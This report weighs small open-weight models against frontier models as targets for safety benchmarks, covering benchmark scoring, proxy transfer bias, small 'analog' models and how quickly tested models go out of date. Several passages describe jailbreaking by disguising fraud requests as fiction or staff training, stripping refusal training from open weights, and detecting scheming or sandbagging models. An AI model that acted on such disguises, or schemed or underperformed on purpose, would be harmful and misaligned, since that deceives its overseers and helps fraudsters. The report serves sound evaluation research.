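# Small Open-Weight Models or Frontier Models as the Target of Safety and Robustness Benchmarks

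## The models, the tests and the question

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that measure how often a language model does something harmful or refuses to. Researchers use them to compare models, check whether a protective measure works and track how behaviour changes between model generations. Benchmark developers also have to decide which models to test.

Suppose a university team has written a new benchmark that tests whether a model will help someone commit fraud, and has a fixed budget for running it. The team could download a dozen small models and run them on its own hardware as often as it likes. Or it could spend the money on testing frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time, most of which outsiders can reach only through the companies that built them. This choice strongly affects what readers can conclude from the scores, and researchers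 disagree about how to make it.

### Weights, and what a tester sees without them

A language model is a long calculation. It converts text into numbers, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a prediction of the next piece of text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters as the numbers that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's units, and people commonly use the two words interchangeably. Training adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. They contain both the model's knowledge and its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, so anyone who has the file of weights has the model.

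An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. As People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains, users can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Testers can also record what happens inside the network while it answers, change the weights and observe the effect, or remove the refusal training altogether. They can keep a copy of the model too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues stress that released weights cannot be recalled when they discuss the risks, but this also lets a sceptic rerun a published test years later on exactly the same model.

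An open-weight release usually includes less than an open-source one, because most developers who publish weights do not release the training data or training code. So even with the weights, the fraud team usually cannot check whether its questions were in the training data. If they were, the scores would be distorted.

A tester uses a closed model through a product or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the company's computers and get a reply. The company keeps the weights and the network's internal workings to itself. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and outsiders may not see that either. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the API for its Claude models never returns the raw reasoning, only a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field. A tester who wants to know whether the model recognised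 a request as fraud before helping with it has to work from the answer and perhaps a summary. The company can also update the model for every user at once. This helps users when the update fixes a flaw, but a tester who repeats a run some weeks later may be measuring a slightly different model.

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to models, from those no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to releases that include weights, data and code without restrictions on use. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API without releasing the weights; Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. A model still counts as closed unless outsiders can download its weights.

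### Size and access are separate matters

A model's size and its openness vary independently, and all four combinations of small or large and open or closed exist in late 2026. Discussions of which models to benchmark often treat the choice as one between small open models and large closed ones.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Gemma 4 12B (Google) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) |
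| Large | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |

Gemma 4 12B has twelve billion parameters. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents it as a model for laptops, and *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) gives its memory requirement as 16 gigabytes. Other Gemma 4 models range from versions for phones to a 31-billion-parameter version for machines with a dedicated graphics processor. These are all small models as this report uses the term, meaning that they can run on one ordinary machine or graphics card.

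Kimi K3.1 Pro is as open as Gemma 4 12B but far larger. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, put its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), more than 230 times as many as Gemma 4 12B. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 175 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only some of the parameters. This saves computation, but the machine still has to store them all.

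An open-weight model can also be a frontier model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its open-weight model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. As a group, though, open-weight models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, a joint statement of safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

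Small closed models are the combination that people most easily forget. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) describes the company's "most capable small model", built for quick and repetitive work such as summaries and customer support. Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title lists its price as 10 cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input and 50 cents per million of output, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same. "Small" is less precise here than it is for Gemma, because companies seldom publish the parameter counts of their closed models and outsiders cannot test whether Haiku 5.5 fits on a graphics card. The label therefore depends on the developer's description and pricing.

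Benchmark results are harder to interpret when the models differ in both size and access. If the fraud team ran its benchmark on Gemma 4 12B and Claude Opus 5.5 and found a large gap, it could not tell whether size, access or the two developers' practices had caused it. Comparing Gemma models of different sizes would hold access and developer fixed, as would comparing Haiku 5.5 with Opus 5.5.

Researchers can inspect, alter and keep any model whose weights they have, but low running costs come mostly from small size. A team that cannot afford the hardware for Kimi K3.1 Pro can still query it through Moonshot's API, but it then sees about as little of the model's internals as it would with a closed model.

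### What a safety benchmark consists of

A typical safety benchmark has four parts: prompts, the model's answers, a judge and a score.

Suppose the fraud team writes 50 harmful requests, including one for an email that poses as a bank to collect passwords. Most current models would refuse that request if it were worded plainly, so the team disguises each request in four ways, for example as a scene in a novel or as training material for bank staff, which gives 200 prompts. Disguising a request to get past a model's safeguards is called jailbreaking. A benchmark built this way measures robustness, meaning how well a model's safe behaviour holds when inputs are reworded, unusual or written by an attacker.

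The team then sends every prompt to the model and stores its responses. Seemingly minor details can affect the results, such as the standing instructions that precede each prompt or the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. Some benchmarks also give the model tools, such as a simulated email account, and record how it uses them as well as what it writes.

Next, the judge labels each answer as harmful, safe or unclear. The judge can be a person, but reading thousands of answers is slow, so many teams use an automated judge, a second language model with written instructions for labelling.

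The score is a count turned into a percentage. The two most common ones are the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that get a model to do what it should refuse, and the refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. For one model and the team's 200 prompts they might come out like this:

- Attack success rate: 30 harmful answers out of 200 attempts = 15%
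- Refusal rate: 160 refusals out of 200 attempts = 80%

The attack success rate and the refusal rate do not add up to 100% because in the remaining ten cases the model neither refused nor helped. It may have misunderstood the disguised request and written a harmless story about a bank. A low attack success rate can come from caution or from incompetence, and the refusal rate helps to distinguish them.

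A refusal rate also means little without knowing which prompts it covers. Developers want a high rate on harmful requests, but a model that often refuses harmless ones, such as a question about how to recognise a fake bank email, is of little use. A model that refused every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, so a careful benchmark includes harmless prompts too.

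The 15% figure comes from counting each attempt separately. The team could instead count how many of the 50 requests got through in at least one of their four disguises. The thirty successes might come from as few as eight requests (16%) or as many as thirty (60%), and an attacker who can keep trying cares more about the number of requests.

The judge also introduces error. If it caught all 30 harmful answers but also marked one in twenty of the other 170 as harmful, the measured rate would rise from 15% to about 19%. Chance adds further uncertainty. For 200 independent attempts, the usual 95% margin around a rate of 15% is about five percentage points either way, and it is probably wider here because four disguises of one request are not independent trials. A three-point difference between two models would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference.

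### What the scores are for

The same 200 prompts can serve at least four purposes, and each puts different demands on the model under test.

One use of a safety benchmark is choosing a product. A bank that wants an assistant for its customers needs to know which of the available assistants is hardest to use for fraud. It has to test them in the form its customers will use, which often includes more than a model. ChatGPT, an example given by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing, and a provider may add filters that block harmful text. Scores for a model the bank would never buy are of little use to it, however careful the measurement.

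A government institute might use the benchmark to estimate present danger, meaning what fraudsters can do this month with the models they can get. Availability matters, and so does capability, because a model that writes clumsy scam emails adds little to what criminals can already do. For open-weight models, the institute also has to consider altered copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call for extra testing of open-weight models before release because malicious users can fine-tune them and remove their protections.

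Testing a defence is a different task. Suppose a researcher has a new training method meant to help models recognise disguised requests. She has to apply it to a model and compare the result with an untreated copy, so she needs a model she can train. How many people use that model matters less at this stage. If her defence were instead a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model, she could test it without changing any weights.

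The last purpose is to learn whether a pattern holds across models, such as larger models being harder to fool than smaller ones. This requires a series of models that differ in size and as little else as possible, because testing a single model, however advanced, can't reveal such a pattern. The study's value depends on whether the pattern continues beyond the largest model tested.

The best target may therefore differ by purpose, and even people who share a purpose disagree about four considerations. The first is obsolescence, meaning how long a result stays informative when developers replace their models every few months. The second is cost, and whether a team would learn more by spending the money for a few frontier runs on many small models, with many prompts and repetitions. The third is realism, which depends on whether small models fail in the same ways, and for the same reasons,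 as the systems people rely on. The fourth is inspection, meaning how much a tester needs to look inside a model, or change it, to understand why it behaved as it did.

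## Arguments about when one model can stand in for another

A proxy model is one that researchers test in place of the model their conclusion is about. If the fraud team runs its 200 prompts on Gemma 4 12B and then writes that "language models" can be talked into helping with fraud, Gemma is a proxy for all other language models, including closed ones. Whether that is reasonable depends on transfer, the extent to which a result on one model holds on another. Most people in this debate think that some results transfer and others don't. They disagree about how often transfer fails, and about whether a tester could notice the failure without running the frontier model too.

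### The case for frontier models

Two prominent statements of this case come from companies that build frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason why the company exists. Anthropic grants that small models could in principle be enough, but thinks that in practice they are not, because large models differ from small ones in kind and can change suddenly as they grow. It then gives four more specific reasons:

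- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
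- If future large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

These reasons do not all favour the same target. The worry about near-human systems and the need for evidence of danger are reasons to test the most capable model available. Learning how behaviour changes as models grow requires testing a series of models, including small ones. The claim about methods concerns ability, so once small models can criticise their own answers competently, researchers no longer need a frontier model to study Constitutional AI.

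In the same document, Anthropic also describes a use for small models. It planned to study traits such as deception by deliberately training them into models too weak to be dangerous, and it said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. In a footnote, it adds that API access is not enough for effective safety research on large models, because fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) require developing the models in-house. The fraud team, with an API key and a budget, would get only part of the benefit Anthropic describes.

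Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023): "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." He gives no examples. He uses this to support a broader claim that progress in safety and progress in capability often have to come together. It is weak evidence about which models safety research needs, because OpenAI's researchers may simply have spent most of their time on the most capable ones. Counting published safety papers by the kind of model each one needed is a better test. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in concluding that safety research needs frontier models, though Anthropic acknowledges that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

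A blunter version appears in the comments under *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Commenters were discussing what a company should do during a pause in AI development. One argued that if safety research needs frontier models, its results will not carry over to models much stronger than the next generation. Another doubted that anyone could do research that carries over that far without frontier models, and compared it to making a Boeing 787's jet engines more reliable with only Second World War propeller planes to work on.

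The comparison works for faults that exist only in jet engines, but less well for aviation safety as a whole, since pilots still use preflight checklists, which date from the propeller era. It therefore does not show which kind of problem a given benchmark measures.

The same commenter also argued that if a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models, a researcher who never checks it on the new models loses a quarter of its expected value. If the risk is independent each time, the chance that the method still works after three generations is 0.75³, or about 42%. But this applies equally to a method developed on today's frontier models, which will also be three generations old one day. The argument therefore supports retesting, regardless of which model the researcher started with. The first commenter still regarded scaled-down experiments as a critical test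 bed.

### The case for smaller and older models

In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (2025), a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt calls it "mostly right" that research on current models is worth less because they are much weaker than the models people worry about. But he expects AI systems to take over much of the work of running experiments. Computing power would then become scarcer relative to labour, giving researchers more reason to run many experiments on small models and extrapolate from them.

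Greenblatt illustrates this with an experiment that takes a million forward passes, where one forward pass is a single run through the network's calculation. An AI acting as the researcher spends another 1,000 passes setting it up. If ten times as much design effort would produce an equally informative experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute to run, the total would fall from 1,001,000 passes to the equivalent of 20,000, half for the design and half for the run. A laboratory could then run about fifty such experiments with the compute the original needed. This assumes that the smaller experiment is equally informative, and Greenblatt says that in practice it will not recover all of the value.

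His other argument, which is not about cost, is that some safety experiments need a weaker model as the control, so a frontier model cannot replace it. A developer may one day be unable to rule out that its best model is scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Researchers can test a method for detecting bad behaviour by training the behaviour into one copy of a model and seeing whether the method can tell that copy from a clean one. If the original model was already scheming, there is no clean copy, so they would need a model they trust, which may be a weaker one. They could also look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, by checking whether a capability that rises steadily across trusted models suddenly stalls in a more powerful one.

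Eli's post *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, which drew the jet-engine comment, also contains an argument for less capable models. Eli wants to know how training shapes behaviour, including simple things like why most models name the octopus as their favourite animal. Finding out would take many training runs that branch off from saved stages of the same model. In a footnote, Eli weakly guesses that models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could teach researchers most of what they want to know. Even that work would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so these models are modest only by frontier standards.

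In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026), Ehud Reiter, a researcher in natural language processing, argues that once the tested models are out of date, readers have little reason to care whether a version of GPT beat a version of Gemini. He considers the best score across a group of models more useful, because it indicates how close a problem is to being solved. He considers a failure that every model in the group shares the most useful result, since it may reflect a limitation of the technology.

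Reiter's example is a randomised study of chatbots as medical assistants. Volunteers acted out health scenarios and tried to identify a relevant condition with a model's help. They succeeded 42–54% of the time with GPT-4o, 39–50% with Llama 3 and 34–40% with Command R+. Reiter cares little about this order, which is not a reliable guide to how the models' successors will perform. He finds it more interesting that a control group without these chatbots, who could use a search engine for instance, succeeded 55–67% of the time. He finds it very interesting that all three models did much better when they received the written scenario directly. The models had the medical knowledge, but it did not help enough when a patient had to explain the problem.

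This argument supports testing several different models and looking for what they share, but the models need not be small. It doesn't suit every purpose equally well, since a bank choosing an assistant this month still needs the ranking. A failure shared by three models from 2024 may also be absent from the models of 2026, although Reiter says anyone who claims this should have solid experimental data.

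### Sampling error and transfer bias

A standard result in statistics makes it possible to compare the costs of the two choices. Let *p* be the true failure rate of the model that the tester cares about, *q* the true failure rate of the proxy, and *m* the rate that the tester measures on the proxy. The error in using *m* as an estimate of *p* has two parts:

*m* − *p* = (*m* − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)

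The term *m* − *q* is sampling error, the luck of which prompts and answers happened to be in the test. It averages out to zero over many repetitions. The term *q* − *p* is transfer bias, the real difference between the two models, which is the same in every repetition. Squaring the error and averaging over repetitions gives:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance of a measured failure rate is *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* for *n* independent runs, and its square root is the standard error. More runs reduce the variance but do not change the bias.

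Suppose the fraud team wants to estimate a frontier system's failure rate, and the true rate is 2%. The team has the budget for either 500 runs on that system or 50,000 runs on a small model that fails 5% of the time.

| | Frontier system | Small model as proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 500 | 50,000 |
| True failure rate | 2% | 5% |
| Standard error | 0.63 points | 0.10 points |
| Transfer bias | 0 points | 3 points |
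| Typical error (root of the mean squared error) | 0.63 points | 3.00 points |

Testing the small model gives a far more precise estimate, but for the wrong model. The team would report about 5%, with a 95% margin of about 0.2 points either way, when the true figure for the frontier system was 2%. The margin would not reflect this difference, and a million more runs on the small model would not correct it.

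Testing the small model as a proxy gives a more accurate estimate of the frontier system's failure rate only if the proxy's squared bias is smaller than the reduction in variance. In squared percentage points, the variance is 0.392 for the frontier test and about 0.010 for the proxy test, a difference of 0.382. The square root of that difference is 0.62, so 50,000 runs on the small model give a better estimate than 500 on the frontier system only if the two failure rates are within about 0.62 percentage points of each other.

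The team does not know the bias in advance and would have to test the frontier system to measure it. If it used 500 runs for that and subtracted the measured gap from the small model's score, it would get the frontier score back, with the same standard error. Calibrating a proxy is useful when the gap is stable enough to reuse, for instance on the next ten sets of prompts. Experiments are needed to find out whether gaps are that stable.

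Safety can differ widely between models in the same family. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of safety, security and privacy, Google's Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at one billion parameters, 8.6% at four billion, 15.6% at twelve billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. Using the smallest model's rate as an estimate for the largest would give a figure 8.3 points too low. If these figures are the true rates, testing the largest model on twenty independent prompts would estimate its rate with a smaller typical error than testing the smallest on any number of prompts. Manual inspection showed one reason for the gap. When asked how to manipulate a teammate into taking the blame for an error, the smallest model refused, while the largest gave a strong disclaimer and then detailed instructions.

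A tester with several small models can try to extrapolate from their scores to a larger model instead of relying on one score. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) does this for probes, classifiers that monitor a language model by reading its internal activity. Formulas fitted on the smallest models of a family predicted the probe's error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This is encouraging for one step up in size within a family, but a frontier model may be many steps larger and belong to another developer.

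### Comparing defences, and testing a model that is then replaced

Transfer bias matters less when the tester wants to compare failure rates than when the tester wants to estimate one. Suppose a researcher in the invented example compares two defences, A and B. The frontier system fails 2.0% of the time with A and 1.4% with B, while the small model fails 5.0% and 4.4% of the time. Both of the small model's rates are 3 percentage points too high, but the difference between defences is 0.6 points on either model. With 500 runs per defence on the frontier system, the standard error of the difference is about 0.82 points, so the researcher would probably miss it. With 50,000 runs per defence on the small model, the standard error is about 0.13 points, and B's advantage would be clear.

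The bias cancels completely only if it is the same for both defences. If B instead prevents 30% of the failures that occur under A on either model, the small model's rate falls from 5.0% to 3.5%. That is a difference of 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 on the frontier system. The small model's results still rank the defences correctly but overstate B's advantage in points. Even the ranking could be wrong if B relied on an ability that the small model lacked, such as following a long safety policy. A researcher who compares defences on a proxy therefore needs some understanding of why they work. Greenblatt makes a related point when he says that relying more on weak models would favour techniques with principled reasons to work on stronger ones.

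The frontier score also becomes a proxy when the developer replaces the system. If the successor fails 4% of the time, the old frontier score of 2% is off by 2 points and the small model's 5% is off by only 1. If the successor fails 1% of the time, the old frontier score is off by 1 point and the small model's by 4. Closeness in capability or a shared developer gives some reason to expect the old frontier system to be the better guide, but doesn't guarantee it. So a team that tests a frontier system for lasting knowledge, rather than to inform a decision this month, also relies on results transferring from one model to another.

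### The proposal for small "analog" models

Small models might stand in for frontier models better if they were built to differ from them in as few ways as possible. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), all from the company Martian, propose in *Position* that governments require every laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish the weights of a small "analog" of it. The analog would have the same or a closely matching architecture and the same training data and objectives. The laboratory would then refine it by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters and be released one to three months after it, under a permissive licence.

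This would be an improvement on Gemma for the fraud team, because the analog would share its developer and training data with the closed model the team cares about. The one-to-three-month delay is also tolerable for a benchmark that takes that long to write.

Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an analog with eight billion parameters at $92,759:

| Step | Graphics-processor hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
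| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the frontier model | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | – | $1,813 |

They describe this as about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, which implies a frontier budget of some $93 million. The 0.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. They note that scaling laws suggest cost rises in proportion to size when the training data stays the same, so an analog 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's size would cost roughly 0.5% to 5% as much, or about $460,000 to $4.6 million. They reply that the analog can share infrastructure such as data annotation and training pipelines with the main run. But processor time makes up 98% of their estimate, and sharing a pipeline does not reduce it. The size cap also allows larger analogs than the one they priced. An analog of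 Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, could have 14 billion to 140 billion, and a model at the top of that range would not run on a laptop. A few million dollars is still a small expense for a frontier laboratory, so the proposal is viable even at a much higher price.

The claim that results transfer is more doubtful. Upadhyay and colleagues say that safety methods reliably carry over from small models to frontier ones, but in the experiments they describe on steering a model's behaviour through its internal activity, the receiving models had at most eight billion parameters. Under their size limits, a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. A method can also carry over between models with very different benchmark scores. A training technique might halve the failures of both models even though one fails 2% of the time and the other 10%, so the analog's score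 would be a poor estimate of the frontier model's.

Distillation might not preserve safety behaviour either. *aiXamine* (2026), a study of trade-offs between safety, security and privacy, found that post-training was the main influence on a model's balance of safety and usefulness. It also found that distillation methods aimed at reasoning or at following instructions produced markedly different safety profiles. An analog with its own distillation and safety training could therefore be more or less cautious than its parent. The laboratory would control both steps and have an incentive to release an analog that reflected well on its product.

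A modest, stable bias might be manageable. The most serious difficulty is behaviour that the analog does not show at all. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that a behaviour that emerges only above some size cannot, by definition, be studied on proxies below it. If the analog never deceived its user in 50,000 runs, the team could be confident that the analog's own rate was below about 0.006%, but it would have learned nothing about a frontier model capable of more elaborate deception. The same paper argues that experiments on proxies alone cannot establish that results are predictable across sizes, so testing more small models would not remove the need to check at the larger size.

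Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that analogs might not show behaviours unique to frontier models, and they ask for continuing validation. Proxies can still be useful. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But the developers could check that prediction because they also had the large model. Outsiders with only an analog could not check it, so a workable mandate would probably have to make laboratories run the same safety tests on both models and publish both sets of scores, including any that differ.

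## Surveys of how fast tested models and benchmarks go out of date

A published safety score can go out of date because developers replace the model that researchers tested, or because the benchmark no longer separates the newest models from one another. Rerunning the same prompts on a newer model solves only the first problem, since an outdated benchmark needs new or harder prompts. Several surveys from 2026 measure how common these problems are. Most of the papers they cover concern medicine, coding or general ability rather than safety, so their figures are better evidence of how researchers choose models than of how safety scores change.

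### How old the tested models are

The simplest measure is the age of a study's newest model at publication. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) reports a median of 474 days, or almost 16 months, across 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because a model released in late 2022 could not yet be very old.

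Developers had usually released a newer model by the time a study was published. Among 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. A successor is a later model in the same developer's line. It may not have done better on the task studied, and the older model may still have been available.

Slow peer review explains only part of this. Gabashvili found usable submission dates for 545 journal articles. The newest model each article tested was a median of 299 days old at submission, and publication took a median of 137 more days. Of the articles in this group that were published after a successor model's release, 80.6% had also been submitted after that release, so even instant peer review would not have kept them current.

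Preprints tested newer models than journal submissions did, with a median age of 218 days at posting. After adjustment for the year and for how each paper entered the sample, the difference was 109 days. It was no longer significant in a regression with more controls, so posting a preprint may matter less than it appears from the raw figures.

Submission dates cannot show whether researchers worked slowly or started with old models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, tried to separate the two using 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research. The median randomised trial tested a model family released seven quarters (21 months) before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. The main difference was that 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.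 Among papers that named a model family still under development, trials were only 0.02 quarters behind other study designs, which suggests that the time trials take to run is not the main reason for the gap.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from the choice of model. The evidence is thin, because only 22 trials named a family still under development. The comparison also can't fully distinguish trials that took a long time from trials that chose an outdated model. For example, a trial that began with GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when that model powered the free version of ChatGPT, would count as a test of a discontinued family if it appeared in 2026.

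Researchers move to newer models, but too slowly to keep up with new releases. The mean lag in the medical literature grew from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced. This is easier for a benchmark than for a trial with patients. The fraud team could spend months writing and checking its 200 prompts on the cheapest model, then choose the models for the published comparison in the last few weeks.

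### How far behind the frontier they are

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares models by capability rather than age, because a developer may release a flagship and a much weaker, cheaper model on the same day. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, scaled so that GPT-5 gets 150. For each paper, it subtracts the score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

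They began with 112,303 candidate records and used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks. They could calculate the gap for 12,668 of these papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each publication year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers do not report. Among the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read, only 18.4% gave a date. For the rest they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, and then tried other assumptions:

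| Test date used where the paper gives none | Median gap (ECI points) |
| --- | --- |
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| None assumed: only the 746 usable papers that state a date | 3.52 |

The median paper was behind the frontier in every version of the analysis, but the gap may be only a third as large as the headline figure. The 3.52-point figure is not a clean correction, since researchers who report their test dates may also choose their models more carefully. Gringras and Salahshoor counted papers that say only "ChatGPT" as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they guessed the version from the date instead, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

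Part of the gap is time lag, which comes from testing last year's flagship after this year's has come out. Another part is what Gringras and Salahshoor call tier lag, which comes from testing a cheaper model when its developer already offers a stronger one of the same generation. A study of GPT-4o mini has a tier lag if GPT-4o was available at the time. The fraud team's study would also have one if the team tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and left out Opus 5.5, even if they published the results the next day. Working faster reduces time lag but not tier lag, which is often caused by limited budgets.

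Tier lag is harder to measure. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers that tested a model when a higher-scoring one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. They found 4,014, with a median gap of 12.63 points. But in 2,588 of these, the two models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, excludes this pair and reduces the median to 8.54. The gap is also always positive, because the search only included papers where a higher-scoring model was available. These figures therefore indicate how much weaker the cheaper models were, but not how often researchers chose them for their price.

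### How far behind open-weight and small models are

Researchers who need a model's weights usually have to use models that are behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Other reports give longer lags, such as the 3 to 12 months in the *Singapore Consensus*, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions.

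Estimates of the lag differ in what they count as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model once the closed model is no longer statistically significantly better. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight and a half months behind. But the uncertainty ranges of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so a rule based on significance can give a shorter lag. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, its average lag would rise from four months to six.

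The estimated lag also depends on what is tested. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate from the UK government's AI institute, four to seven months. The longest figures come from comparing countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been 4 to 14 months behind American ones since 2023, averaging seven months. People sometimes quote this as the lag of open-weight models because many of the best ones are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

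Epoch AI says its four-month estimate of the lag between open and closed models may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, dates when models first reach a given score. This method may overstate the lag if testers run more closed models than open ones, because a closed model is then more likely to reach that score early by luck.

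These estimates concern the best open-weight models, most of which are far too large for one graphics card. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate for smaller ones. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. When compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9, which is between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), a year older, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), ten months older. An earlier case suggests a slightly longer lag. Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, scored 119.5, still a little below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (121.8).

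A model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card seems to be roughly a year behind the frontier when it is released. This estimate is based on two comparisons with wide uncertainty ranges, and compression may make the downloaded model somewhat worse than the hosted version.

The median paper in *Frontier Lag* was 10.45 points behind the frontier, mostly with closed models. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were closer, at 8 points behind, and Qwen 3.5 Flash was only about 12 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in the same month. A team that tests a brand-new small model may therefore be about as far from the frontier as a typical paper. Both open-weight options are further behind than papers that state their test date, which had a gap of 3.52 points.

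Publication delay adds to the gap between small and frontier models. If a small model is a year behind the frontier at release and is as old at publication as the median model in Gabashvili's survey, the results describe a level of capability that the frontier reached about 28 months before publication. For a model that was at the frontier at release, the figure would be about 16 months. Testing frontier models therefore reduces the lag by about a year, but the results are still far from current unless the team also publishes quickly.

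### Which findings last longer than the model

Gringras and Salahshoor note that a conclusion drawn from an outdated model is not necessarily wrong. They reran none of the experiments, so they do not know how many conclusions would change with a better model. They did not find that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, a pattern one might expect if outdated models caused many of the failures in the literature. The difference was 0.29 points in the other direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

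An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts surveyed draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. A general claim such as "AI refuses 80% of fraud requests" may be false within a few months, while "GPT-4o mini refused 80% of our prompts in March" remains true even after newer models come out.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, proposes sorting claims by how quickly they are likely to age. The proposal comes with an audit of 40 studies, in which the newest model had a median age of 281 days at publication (395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints). Iacono chose the studies for variety, coded them alone and produced the whole paper in two days with the help of GPT-5.6, so the larger surveys are better evidence on age. The classification is more useful here. The examples in the last column apply it to the fraud benchmark:

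| Type of claim | How fast it ages, according to Iacono | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current capability or ranking | Fast, after a major new release | Model A resists disguised requests better than model B |
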